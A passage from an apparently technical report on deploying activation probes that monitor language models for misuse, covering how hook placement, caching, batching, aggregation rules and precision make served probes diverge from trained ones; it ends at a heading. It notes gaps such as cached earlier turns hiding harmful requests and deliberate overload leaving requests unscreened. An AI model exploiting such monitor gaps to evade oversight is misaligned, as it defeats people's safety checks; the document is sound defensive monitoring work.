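Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that dataset messages inside a fixed question are nearly as good for training probes as the model's own output, which would then not need to be generated and labelled. This is mostly true for probes that combine many tokens. For probes that take the maximum over tokens, the difference averaged only about one point for the five Llama and Qwen models, but 11 points for the two Gemma models. The conclusion doesn't hold for last-token probes, which lost 15 points on average and were barely better than chance when trained on dataset responses alone.

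Some of the gap in this comparison could come from the labels rather than from who wrote the text, because the dataset messages used the dataset's labels, while the model's own output was labeled by what the model did. A developer also needs a sample of benign answers from the served model to check whether a threshold chosen on dataset text gives the intended false-positive rate on the model's own answers. Benign answers are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

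## Does the hook read the same vector?

Even when both pipelines process identical tokens, a hook at "layer 20" may read a different vector in each. In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, then the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes probes trained on three vectors in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the additions. All three normally have the same length.

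### What "layer 20" means

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a list called `hidden_states`. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the list starts with the embedding output, which is each token's starting vector, and then has one entry per layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and returns 33 entries, as a user shows in the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2*. The starting vector is entry 0, so entry 20 is the stream after 20 layers.

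A hook on a layer's output follows a different count. Programmers number the layers themselves from 0, so the output of layer 20 is the stream after 21 layers. vLLM's Llama code also numbers layers from 0, but it captures the stream just before the chosen layer runs. Each of these labels therefore refers to the same vector, the stream after 20 layers:

| Convention | Label |
|---|---|
| Entry in Hugging Face's `hidden_states` | 20 |
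| Layer id for capture in vLLM's Llama code | 20 |
| Hook on a layer's input, counting from 0 | 20 |
| Hook on a layer's output, counting from 0 | 19 |

A developer who trains a probe on Hugging Face's entry 20 and then hooks the output of layer 20 reads one layer too late.

In vLLM's Llama code, the count can also restart partway through the model. This happens under pipeline parallelism, which divides a large model's layers among several GPUs, because the count starts at 0 in each group of layers. Suppose a 32-layer model runs in two groups of 16. Id 10 matches a layer in both groups, but only the last group returns its captured vectors, so the result is the stream after 26 layers instead of 10. Id 20 doesn't match a layer in either group.

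Asking for the last layer's output may fail for another reason. vLLM's documentation on saving activations, *Hidden State Extraction*, tells users to pass the total number of layers as the id. But the Llama code checks the ids only before each layer, so id 32 would match nothing in a 32-layer model. The documentation and the code may be from different versions of vLLM.

### Before or after normalisation

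Llama models normalise the stream before each attention step, before each MLP and once more after the last layer. They use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS) and multiplies each component by a learned gain g_i:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / √((1/d) Σ x_j² + ε)

Here d is the number of components, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all gains equal 1, the result points in the same direction as x but has an RMS of 1. In a trained model, the gains differ between components, which changes the direction as well.

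The stream stays unnormalised from layer to layer, so Hugging Face's intermediate `hidden_states` entries are normally unnormalised, but the last entry is ambiguous. The library also returns a separate `last_hidden_state`, which for Llama models comes after the final normalisation. Hugging Face warns that this doesn't always match the last entry of `hidden_states`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. Many people assume the two are the same. For example, ciaoyizhen proposed replacing one with the other in a Hugging Face training library and called them "functionally equivalent".

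The number of hidden states a model returns doesn't show whether the last one comes before or after the final normalisation. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user gets the expected 13 vectors from a 12-layer model but can't tell which kind the last one is.

vLLM states that the last-layer vectors from its extraction feature are not normalised. vLLM's Llama model does normalise its ordinary final output, so the same engine can produce both versions. A probe trained on Llama's `last_hidden_state` would therefore receive the wrong version from the extraction feature.

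Suppose such a probe has b = −3 and a threshold of 0, and w·x is 2 for some harmless text. The score is −1, so the text passes. If the hook reads the unnormalised vector instead, and that vector has an RMS of 10 and all gains are 1, w·x becomes 20 and the score becomes 17, so the text is flagged. The RMS varies between texts, so the error can also change their ranking.

If the probe expects normalised vectors but vLLM returns unnormalised ones, the serving code can apply the model's final normalisation to them. The reverse mismatch is harder to fix, because the serving code can't recover the original RMS from the normalised vector alone.

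Hugging Face's serving engine once had a bug of this kind, fixed in the commit *Fix: don't apply post layernorm in SiglipVisionTransformer*. SigLIP is a model that turns images into vectors for a language model to use. The reference code for LLaVA-NeXT, which combines the two, takes SigLIP's vectors before a normalisation step, but the serving engine took them after it. The wrong vectors went to a language model rather than a probe. The commit message includes no measurement of the effect.

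### One stream in two tensors

vLLM's Llama layer returns two tensors (arrays of numbers): the MLP output and the residual, which is the stream before that output is added. The next layer's normalisation step adds them, because vLLM merges the addition with the normalisation.

Suppose the residual is (3, 0, 1) and the block's MLP output is (−1, 2, 0). The full stream is their sum, (2, 2, 1). A probe with w = (2, −1, 1), b = 0 and a threshold of 2 gives these scores:

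| What the hook reads | Vector | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | flag |
| Block output only | (−1, 2, 0) | −4 | no flag |
| Normalised stream, all gains 1 | (1.15, 1.15, 0.58) | 1.73 | no flag |

Only the first reading is correct, and only the first raises a flag. The third score is 3 divided by the stream's RMS, √3.

The second mistake is easy to make because the same line of code was correct in older versions of Hugging Face's library. There, a Llama layer returned a tuple (an ordered group of values) whose first element was the full stream, so hooks commonly read `output[0]`. In vLLM's Llama code, `output[0]` is the MLP output alone. After 20 layers, the stream is the sum of 41 vectors (the starting vector, 20 attention outputs and 20 MLP outputs), and a hook on `output[0]` reads only one of them.

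Reading only the second tensor usually causes a smaller error, because the residual already contains everything except the latest MLP output. But the score can still be far off. In the example, it would be 7, more than twice the correct value.

vLLM's own capture code adds the two tensors before saving them. Someone who writes a custom hook can do the same, or can read the second output of the next layer's normalisation step, which is the completed sum. The first output of that step is the normalised vector from the last row of the table, so taking the wrong element there also gives a plausible score.

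### Partial sums across GPUs

Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices inside each layer among several GPUs. For the last matrix of an MLP, each GPU computes a full-length vector, and the GPUs then sum these vectors in an operation called an all-reduce to get the real output. Before the all-reduce, each GPU holds only a partial sum, which has the same shape as the real output but different values.

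Suppose two GPUs share the work in the example, and the MLP output (−1, 2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1, −2) on the first GPU and (−2, 1, 2) on the second. If the code adds the residual (3, 0, 1), as it should, but does so before the all-reduce, the first GPU gives a score of 6 and the second a score of 4. The correct score is 3. The same code gives the correct score on a developer's single-GPU machine, where there are no partial sums.

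Whether a hook can read partial sums depends on the model code. By default, the MLP in vLLM's Llama code combines the parts before returning its output. In another vLLM routine, the MLP or attention step leaves its output in parts, and one fused operation then performs the all-reduce, adds the residual and normalises the result. vLLM's compiler normally fuses these three steps automatically, so they may run as one operation even if they are separate in the source code.

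On its fast path, this routine writes the new stream into the memory that held the partial output. If a hook kept a reference to that memory instead of a copy, the reference would first point to (1, 1, −2) and then, once the operation finished, to (2, 2, 1). The hook would then hold the correct vector by accident, until a later step overwrites it. On the slower path, which the engine uses when the fast one is unavailable, the same memory may still hold the partial output, so the score could depend on which path the engine took.

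### Libraries that change the model's vectors

Research libraries can introduce a difference before serving begins. TransformerLens, a popular library for studying the internals of language models, reimplements each model in its own code. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that this gives every model the same hook names but may introduce subtle differences from the original model.

TransformerLens also has options that rewrite a model's weights during loading without changing its predictions. One of them, centring, removes the mean from everything that a layer writes to the stream. This doesn't affect GPT-2's predictions, because its LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway before rescaling. But it changes a probe's score by −m Σ w_i, where m is the mean that was removed. If the vector (2, 2, 1) came from such a model, centring would turn it into (0.33, 0.33, −0.67), and the score would fall from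 3 to −0.33. Centring isn't valid for Llama, because its RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean.

Folding moves the gains of a normalisation step into the weights that follow it. This leaves the residual stream unchanged, but a hook placed after the normalisation now reads the step's input divided by its RMS, without the gains. A serving engine that uses the published weights still applies the gains at that point, so a probe trained on the folded model at this hook would receive vectors whose components are scaled differently from those it was trained on.

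These options can be hard to spot in an old training script. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* loads GPT-2 with a call that specifies only the model and the hardware. A probe trained on a model loaded this way depends on the library's default settings at the time.

### Releases that change what a layer returns

Updating a library can break a hook that used to work. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a tensor directly instead of a tuple, which "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

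Suppose a batch contains eight texts of 100 tokens each, with 4,096 components per activation. In the old version, the output was a tuple, and `output[0]` took the 8 × 100 × 4,096 tensor out of it. In the new version, the output is the tensor itself, so `output[0]` selects the first text, with shape 100 × 4,096. Some later steps would fail because a dimension is missing, but code that finds the last token by counting dimensions from the end would still return a single vector, from the first text. If the program then assigns that vector's score to a column of eight, numerical libraries automatically copy it into every row, and all eight texts get the first text's score. With one text per batch, the score would be correct.

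The same kind of change can also cause a crash. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) repaired an NVIDIA example that replaced Llama's layers with faster ones. The replacement layers still returned a tuple, but from transformers 4.57 the rest of the model expected a tensor, so the program crashed when it applied a tensor operation to the tuple. A probe's hook that reads `output[0]` raises no such error, because that operation works on both types.

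The format of `hidden_states` can also differ between models. NVIDIA's *model output utils* explains that it is usually a tuple with one tensor per layer, but that some custom models store only the final tensor there to save memory. Code that takes the last element to get the last layer works on the tuple, but on the single tensor it returns the last text of the batch. NVIDIA supplies a function that handles both formats.

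Sometimes the hook doesn't run. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes a newer system that collects hidden states with hooks on a registered type of layer. If a developer builds a model directly with a custom or quantised replacement for that layer and doesn't update the register, the hooks don't run. The standard loading function updates the register automatically. A missing vector is also more likely than a wrong one to stop the program.

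### How much signal survives

A hook that is off by one layer probably still captures a usable signal, because each layer only adds to the existing residual stream. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), probes generalised well to nearby layers, and their accuracy declined smoothly with distance.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's preferences at different layers. A probe trained at any tested layer from 26 upwards also predicted well at any other layer in that range. Among layers 29 to 59, the weight vectors of adjacent tested layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. But the weight vectors from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to those from the late layers, and probes transferred poorly between the two groups. An off-by-one error in the layer index is therefore much less serious than confusing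 an early layer with a late one.

However, this experiment measured predictions by their correlation with the correct values. Like AUROC, correlation doesn't reveal a common shift or rescaling of the scores. Suppose w·x = 40 and b = −39, so the score is 1. If the next layer's vector points in the same direction but is 5% longer, w·x becomes 42 and the score becomes 3.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted new probes at ten layers of three models. From three-eighths of the way up the model, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers for each model and concept. A developer who retrains at the served hook point can therefore expect to lose little AUROC. These results don't show that the old weights would work there, because each probe had learned the directions of its own layer.

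The same caution applies to the MLP output. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports "extremely similar results" for probes on the stream and probes on the individual updates, but it trained separate probes for each. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) probes the difference between the stream before and after a layer because this removes much of the information from earlier layers. A frozen probe trained on the full stream would lose that information too if it were given only the MLP output. The drop in accuracy would depend on how much of the probe's signal came from that MLP, and there seem to be no published measurements of this mistake.

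A probe can also get no usable signal from vectors of the right length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) applied probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and the reverse. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. On trivia tasks, the mean AUROC was 48.0%, about the same as guessing, compared with 96.6% for probes on their own model. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples raised the figure to 94.0%, so the information was still there, but the original probe weights didn't correspond to the other model's directions.

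A wrong hook within one model usually has a less drastic effect, because every layer writes to the same stream and directions keep some of their meaning from layer to layer. The batch error from the library update is an exception, because seven of the eight texts receive a score computed from a different text, and those scores contain no information about the texts they are assigned to.

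## Are the same tokens captured and combined while the model is serving?

A hook in the right place can still miss some of a request's tokens, count others twice, or pick up tokens from another user's request. Research code usually runs each text through the model in one pass, so all of the text's activations arrive together. A serving engine splits that work across many passes, and each pass handles requests from many users.

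### Many requests in one tensor

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that engines such as vLLM and SGLang build a new batch for every forward pass. Requests in prefill contribute many tokens, and requests in decode contribute one each. The engine joins all these tokens into a single tensor with one row per token and no separate dimension for requests.

Suppose one pass contains three requests:

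| Rows | Request | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | decode |
| 1 to 5 | B | prefill |
| 6 | C | decode |

A hook that averages over the whole tensor blends three users' texts into one score, and one that takes the last row gives all three users the score of C's token. B's last token is in row 5, but the tensor doesn't mark it, so the hook needs the engine's list of where each request starts.

In the next pass, B contributes only one row. If A has finished, that row may be row 0, which previously held A's token. Code that keeps a running average for each row position would then add B's token to A's average, so the code has to track averages by request ID.

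Some rows may be padding. Engines prepare their fastest code for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad each batch up to the next size, so these seven tokens might run as a batch of eight. vLLM's extraction code also works with a padded token count. The extra row can contain leftover values, which a maximum over all rows would include.

Like the padding bug described earlier, the mixing errors disappear when a developer tests one request at a time.

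### Chunks and cached prefixes

Serving engines often use chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into chunks and processes one per pass so that it doesn't hold up other requests. If a hook overwrites its stored activations on each pass, only the last chunk's activations remain. A last-token probe that runs after the first chunk reads a token from the middle of the prompt instead of the last one. Averaging the chunks' mean scores is also wrong unless the chunks are equally long. Chunk sizes can depend on what else is in the batch, so these bugs can give the same prompt different scores as server load changes.

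Prefix caching causes a larger loss. The engine stores each token's key and value vectors, which later tokens need for attention. When a new prompt begins with text that the engine has already processed, it reuses these stored vectors (the KV cache) and skips the computation for that text. The model's answer stays the same apart from rounding, but the engine doesn't compute residual-stream activations for the skipped tokens, so a hook can't capture them.

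Suppose a probe averages over the whole prompt and flags scores above 0. The product has a system prompt of 900 tokens that score −1 each, and a harmless question adds 100 tokens that score +0.5 each. The correct score is

(900 × −1 + 100 × 0.5)/1,000 = −0.85

so the question passes. If the system prompt is cached and the hook captures only the new tokens, the score is +0.5 and the probe flags the question. The first request after a restart would still get the correct score, because the cache is empty at that point. A quick test on a fresh server could therefore miss the bug completely.

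Missing tokens can also hide misuse. In a long conversation, the earlier turns are usually in the cache, so if the hook captures only new tokens, the probe can't score a harmful request from two turns ago together with the current message.

To fix this for the system prompt, the serving code can compute the prompt's total score (−900) and token count (900) once, and start every request's average from there. This works because an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the system prompt has the same activations for every user, again apart from rounding. The user's 100 tokens then bring the total to −850 and the average to −0.85. The same method works for earlier turns if the code saves the total for each conversation.

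Shire and Kim averaged over the user's tokens only. This also avoids the problem for the system prompt, but earlier user turns can still be missing.

### Tokens that the engine discards or repeats

Many engines speed up decode with a second, smaller model that drafts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, puts the speed-up at two to five times, depending on the method.

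If the small model drafts four tokens and the main model accepts the first two, a hook on the main model will still have captured activations for all four, including the two rejected tokens that the user never sees. The engine replaces the third token and continues from there, so a naive hook records two activations for the third position, one for the rejected token and one for its replacement.

For a mean probe, the serving code could subtract the rejected tokens' scores afterwards. A maximum is harder to correct because a rejected token's score may have overwritten the previous maximum, which the code can't restore unless it saved a copy. It is simpler to update the probe only after the engine has accepted or rejected the tokens.

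When the engine runs out of memory, it may also interrupt a request, delete the request's stored keys and values, and process the same tokens again later. A hook that appends everything it receives then counts these tokens twice.

### Hooks that never run

Blum and colleagues describe an optimisation that can stop hooks from running during serving. At startup, the engine records the GPU operations of a forward pass as a CUDA graph, which it then replays for each batch without involving the CPU. A standard PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it may run only while the engine records the graph.

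The hook's storage could then be empty, which is easy to notice, or it could still contain vectors from the startup run. If the hook kept a reference instead of a copy, it may return the activations of whichever batch ran last, because replays reuse the same memory.

Turning off CUDA graphs makes ordinary hooks work again but slows the engine. Blum and colleagues modified activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two research libraries that don't use CUDA graphs. The average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens. The increase was 1.2% with their own system, OrigaMI, which runs inside the graph.

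*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for reading activations. The team copied vectors from seven places in every layer and measured the slowdown on batches of stored prompts. PyTorch hooks slowed the model by 34% to 60%, compared with 0.4% to 6.8% for the team's tool, DMI. Each team was testing its own product, but both comparisons suggest that a production probe needs a copying step inside the graph.

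Adding a step that copies activations during serving can slightly change the values the model computes, because the compiler can no longer merge the operations on either side of it. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in 16-bit precision. Copying the attention queries or keys changed the output, but copying the residual stream left it bit-for-bit identical.

### What the capture tools do

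Four tools for vLLM handle at least some of these problems. One is part of vLLM itself, and the others are vLLM-Lens from the UK AI Security Institute, vLLM Hook from IBM, and DMI.

| Tool | How it captures activations | Tokens it returns | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own extraction | A dummy draft model stores them in the engine's cache memory | Prompt by default, answer as an option | Needs chunked prefill switched off |
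| vLLM-Lens | PyTorch hooks copy the rows of each request, using the engine's list of boundaries and request IDs | Prompt and answer | Returns them only after the answer is complete |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | A copying step inside the CUDA graph | Last token or all tokens | Its optional PyTorch hooks run only with CUDA graphs off |
| DMI | A copying step inside the CUDA graph, with request IDs attached later | Prompt and answer | Can skip requests under heavy load |

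vLLM's own design should solve the caching problem. Schmitt-Ulms observes that a hidden state belongs to a token and everything before it, exactly as a KV cache entry does. vLLM therefore stores the hidden states in the same kind of paged memory, so when the engine reuses a cached prefix, the prefix's activations should still be available. In the worked example, the probe would get all 1,000 activations.

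However, vLLM has changed its guidance on chunked prefill. Schmitt-Ulms's launch post lists it among the features that the design enables, but the server command in vLLM's documentation for version 0.22 includes an option that switches it off. By June 2026, vLLM had removed that option from its example command but still warned on the same page that chunked prefill "is not compatible with this feature and must be disabled". Chunked prefill is on by default, at least in the version that Blum and colleagues tested, so copying the example command may leave it on. It is safest to switch it off explicitly. Since the launch post's claim about chunked prefill didn't hold up, it would also be wise to test prefix caching before relying on it.

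The same vLLM feature initially saved only the prompt's activations. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* says DMI has an advantage because it also captures the generated answer. vLLM has since added an option to save activations for output tokens, but it is off by default. With the option off, a mean probe trained on whole conversations would get only the prompt's activations and still return a score. vLLM saves the token numbers with the activations, so the serving code can check which tokens it has.

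vLLM's extraction also occupies the place of a draft model in the server's settings. A server probably can't use it and a real draft model at the same time, which would avoid the problem of rejected tokens but give up the speed-up. vLLM-Lens instead removes surplus activations at the end, because the engine sometimes computes more tokens than it returns.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of tokens belongs in the configuration. One of its example probes reads the last prompt token to estimate, before an AI agent acts, whether the agent's next action will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. This probe needs one activation per layer it reads, however long the prompt is. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that, in an earlier version of the plugin, capturing all tokens gave results numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's own extraction. That is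 good evidence that the two tools agree inside the same engine, but the activations from both could still differ from those a probe was trained on using Hugging Face's library.

DMI stores activations separately from the record of which requests and tokens they belong to. Inside the graph, it copies only the raw activations to a buffer on the GPU. The CPU keeps a list of request IDs and token ranges in the order the hooks will run, and later matches it to the buffer's contents. This avoids slowing down the model, but the matching depends on the list and the buffer staying in the same order.

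The amount of data is also a problem. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of activations from an 8-billion-parameter model take up 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. When DMI can't move its data off the GPU quickly enough, it slows the model down by default. Its "best-effort" setting instead stops recording some requests, such as the most recent ones. In an overload test by Yu and colleagues, this reduced the slowdown from 692% to 56%. Skipping requests may be fine for research, but a misuse monitor would leave them unscreened, and an attacker might be able to cause the overload deliberately.

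Computing the probe's score on the GPU avoids most of this traffic. A linear probe produces one number per token, so the same prompt would need about 32 KB at four bytes per score. OrigaMI does this, using one bit per request-probe pair to select the rows each probe reads. But it can't yet run different probes on requests that share a cached prefix.

### How a probe combines its tokens

Even if the serving pipeline captures every token, it can combine their scores differently from the training pipeline. Let s_j be the probe's score for token j of a text with n tokens. Kramár and colleagues compare several rules for combining these scores into one.

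- The **mean** is (1/n) Σ s_j.
- The **exponential moving average** starts at E_0 = 0 and updates at each token to E_j = αs_j + (1 − α)E_{j−1}. Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5, so each new token counts as much as all earlier ones together. The final score is the largest E_j.
- An **attention probe** learns a second number a_j for each token, which measures how relevant the token is. The final score is the weighted average Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j).
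- The **maximum** is the largest s_j.
- The **maximum of rolling means** averages the scores in every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

Their attention and maximum probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, then add up the results of several "heads", each with its own learned weights.

The choice of rule matters most in long texts. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1 and a harmful passage contains ten consecutive tokens that score +5. In the attention probe, +5 tokens have relevance a_j = 3 and the others have 0, so each +5 token gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. The last column replaces the passage with a single harmless token that scores +5.

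| Rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exponential moving average | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 0.01 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean misses the passage in both texts. The attention probe barely detects it in the short text and misses it in the long one, where the ordinary tokens outweigh it. The maximum detects it in both texts but also flags the stray token. In this example, only the maximum of rolling means is correct in all three cases, because a single token can't raise a ten-token average much.

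All of these rules can run during live generation without storing old activations. The mean needs a running total and a count, and the maximum needs the highest score so far. For the rolling means, the code also keeps the most recent token scores. An attention probe seems to need every earlier token, because each new one changes all the weights, but Kramár and colleagues derive a simple update. If A is the current weighted average and Z is the sum of e^(a_j) so far, a new token with relevance a and score s changes them to

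Z_new = Z + e^a

A_new = A + (e^a / Z_new)(s − A)

The code therefore stores only A and Z for each head (in practice log Z, because Z can become too large). These values must carry over from one chunk to the next and from prefill to decode. If they reset at a chunk boundary, the probe scores only the end of the prompt. Saving them for a cached prefix solves the missing-token problem for every rule in the list.

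### Training on short texts, serving on long ones

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini prompts of up to a million tokens. They trained most of their probes on short texts because the activations of long ones didn't fit in their training hardware's memory. Loading the activations piece by piece made training 22 times as expensive.

The long prompts used to test the probes contained short harmful requests hidden in large amounts of code, either at the beginning, at the end or just before the last code repository. The harmless long prompts had the same structure and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless long prompts flagged.

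| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling means with attention | The same | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
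| Rolling means with attention | Maximum | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention, including long texts | Attention | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks and missed almost all of the long ones, as the dilution in the previous example would suggest. Rolling means fixed most of this without any long training texts, doing nearly as well on long inputs as the attention probe trained on long texts.

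The exact order of the best probes is uncertain. Most of the percentages for missed long attacks match whole numbers of errors out of 231 texts. If that was the size of the test set, the difference between 3.03% and 1.73% is only three attacks. Kramár and colleagues report large error bars. For their further experiments, they chose the version that uses rolling means in both training and testing, partly because its results varied less.

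An AI system, AlphaEvolve, also searched for new probe designs. Its best design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. The probe was trained only on short texts, but the search used some long ones to choose among designs, so the probe's success is weaker evidence that short texts are enough.

Three rows in the table deliberately use different rules in training and testing. Replacing the mean with the exponential moving average reduced missed long attacks from 99% to under 2%. Kramár and colleagues could depart from the advice to keep the two pipelines identical because they selected a new threshold for each combination and tested the result. If a serving team changes the rule by accident, the probe keeps its old threshold. In the 1,000-token example above, switching from mean to maximum raises the harmful text's score from −0.94 to 5.00, so a threshold chosen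 for one rule is not valid for the other.

Even a new threshold can fail if the validation texts are too short. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds without long texts, and the attention probe with the maximum rule then flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The maximum score tends to be higher in a longer text because there are more token scores. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens and 4.9 for a million. A threshold 4 standard deviations above the mean would then flag few harmless 1,000-token texts but almost all harmless million-token texts.

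Another analysis in the same paper supports this explanation. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight in choosing the threshold, the same combination of rules flagged only 3.82% of harmless long prompts and missed 2.16% of long attacks. But the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. The new weighting also affected which of 100 training runs they selected, so the threshold may not account for the whole change. Still, the result suggests that much of the 44% came from a threshold that was too low for long inputs rather than from a lack of signal in the activations.

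Kramár and colleagues ran these experiments on complete prompts. They didn't study probes on the model's own answers or check whether a probe could raise an alert partway through an answer, so the error rates don't directly apply to a monitor that updates its score at every generated token.

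## How much do numerical precision and batch size matter?

Even when both pipelines give the model the same tokens and read the same vector, the activations usually differ slightly because the research code and the serving engine round numbers differently. The most direct study of the problem found that these differences had almost no effect on probes that read the prompt. Probes that read the model's answer are less stable, mainly because rounding can change the answer itself.

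### Three number formats

Computers store these numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. The exponent sets the scale, the mantissa holds the digits, and a separate bit stores the sign.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next larger number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
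| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use half the memory of float32. Bfloat16 covers almost the same range as float32, but its numbers are eight times as far apart as those of float16.

Because of rounding, the result of an addition can depend on its order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the two orders work out as follows:

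(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

The order of addition can change the result in bfloat16, which has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Suppose we add two small numbers to 1 and the exact sum is 1.0043. If we add the small numbers together first, the total is just past the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078. If we add them to 1 one at a time, the result stays at 1 because each is too small to get past the midpoint on its own. In float32, the two orders give the same result.

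Each component of an activation comes from sums of thousands of products. GPUs usually keep the running total in float32 and round only the result to 16 bits, so disagreements are rarer than this example suggests. But a total near the midpoint between two 16-bit values can still round either way, and later layers then receive slightly different inputs.

### Why batch size changes the order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for varying results is wrong for language models. According to that explanation, results vary because a GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits each time, and a typical forward pass contains no operation whose order depends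 on which GPU core finishes first.

Batch size can change results because it affects how GPU routines divide up their work. Suppose a routine has to add up 100 numbers for each row of a batch. With 500 rows, each core can add up an entire row. With one row, most cores would be idle, so the routine may split the row into five groups of 20, add up each group on its own core and then combine the subtotals. The numbers are the same, but they are added in a different order, so the result can round differently. Most fast matrix multiplication routines are not batch-invariant, meaning that a row's result can depend on how many other rows are processed with it.

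Prefix caching can have a similar effect. Suppose an attention routine works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Without a cache, the 128 tokens fill four blocks. With a cache, some routines process the cached and new tokens separately, using three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. This changes how the additions are grouped.

A user can't see or control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. The answers should have been identical, because the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other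 eight.

With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to SGLang. The routines make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results still depend on the GPU's architecture.

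### 768 probes under different settings

In a preprint from September 2026, Khatri measured how these differences affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model ran with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in all three number formats. The probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and text messages as spam or not spam.

Khatri read activations after four layers, at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. At each combination of layer and token, he trained a linear probe and two small neural networks at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested them under the other settings. After he excluded Gemma's float16 runs, which had failed, 768 probes remained.

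In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token by a median relative distance of 1.3% in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, the distances for Llama and Qwen were about eight times smaller, as expected from float16's three extra mantissa bits (2³ = 8). In float32, nearly all Llama and Qwen activations were bit-identical across batch sizes.

Matching the number format doesn't guarantee matching activations. For Gemma, changing the batch size within bfloat16 moved the activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from switching between float32 and bfloat16. The other two models showed the same pattern, but they were too big to run in float32 on the GPU that Khatri used for the 16-bit runs, so their comparisons between float32 and the 16-bit formats also involve a change of GPU.

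Changing the numerical precision or batch size had little effect on probes that read the prompt. Their accuracy didn't change in 74% of 1,392 comparisons and never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 test sentences. Khatri trained each probe only once, so it's unclear whether even the largest change is bigger than what retraining with a different random seed would cause.

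He also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs, using probes trained in float32 on the final layer. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of the verdicts flipped.

### When the generated text changes

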